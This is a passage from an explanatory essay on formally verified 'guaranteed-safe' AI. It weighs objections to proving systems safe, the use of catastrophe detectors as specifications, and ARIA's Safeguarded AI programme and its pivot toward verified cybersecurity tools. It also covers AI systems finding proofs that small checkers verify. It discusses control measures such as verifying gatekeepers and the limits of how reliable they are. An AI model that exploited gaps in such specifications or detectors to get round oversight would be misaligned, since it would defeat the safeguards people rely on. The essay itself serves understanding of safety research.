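Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a DNA synthesis machine safe. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, leading researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life.

The reply is that a guarantee needs safe bounds, not exact predictions. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, much as a verifier's relaxation rejects some safe networks. I think the reply is right about bounds, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Someone would have to show that the model of protein interactions is complete, and a virus that can't enter human cells could still destroy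 crops.

The reply also narrows the proposal's scope, suggesting electrical grids and supply chains as good uses but not chatbots, because formally specifying safety for natural language seems intractable. In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when discussing feasibility, but about the need for guarantees on near-future AI when discussing importance. The complaint is fair, since many of the systems people worry about most are general ones that read and write natural language.

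A detector could replace a written definition of harm. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* assumes a program that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophic action. One could connect such a detector to the AI and try to prove that no input triggers it. As with the network that recognises pedestrians, the proof would be only as reliable as the detector.

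Dickson's last objection is that a proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine you are using is the one the proof describes. A user who reaches a chatbot over the internet has no way to check. Cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware could help, but then the user has to trust the hardware.

### The programme since 2024

The British research agency ARIA funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that is trying to build the necessary tools. Dalrymple directed it at first, and Nora Ammann does now. In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway.

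In May 2026, Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million had moved from training models to building tools for modelling and proof. The original plan also sought a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying gatekeeper. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One candidate project is a formally verified firewall for systems such as power grids and air traffic control.

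None of these reasons is a mathematical obstacle, but the programme has moved away from the broader problem that its critics called infeasible and towards software, where people already know how to write precise specifications.

### AI that writes proofs

A proof checker can be a small program, and it doesn't matter who or what found the proof, so even an untrustworthy AI can do the searching. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI found and Lean checked, shows how strong AI systems have become at finding proofs.

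They are also starting to verify real software. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* describes a four-week project in which AI agents proved cryptographic guarantees for parts of the Signal messaging app's protocol. On older versions with known flaws, the system found the flaws and showed that verification could not succeed while they were present. The project did not cover the whole app and built on earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation, and humans reviewed the key stages.

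As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes more important. Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. AI can help by drafting a specification or pointing out a surprising consequence of it. But if the specification leaves out people in wheelchairs, even a perfect proof won't cover them.

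A better prover also can't find a short proof that doesn't exist, and unless NP equals coNP, some safe networks have none.

Ammann's answer for neural controllers is to train a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, that takes much less computation to check than to find. The check can still be slow, and for the planar quadrotor it took 58 hours.

AI may help more by changing the system that needs a proof. When a system needed a controller, the language model that Cao and colleagues tested proposed a short formula for one, and a short formula is much easier to reason about than a large network. If AI can write an ordinary program that does the job and comes with a proof, nobody has to verify a network. That option isn't available for tasks such as recognising a pedestrian, which engineers gave to networks because nobody could write the program.
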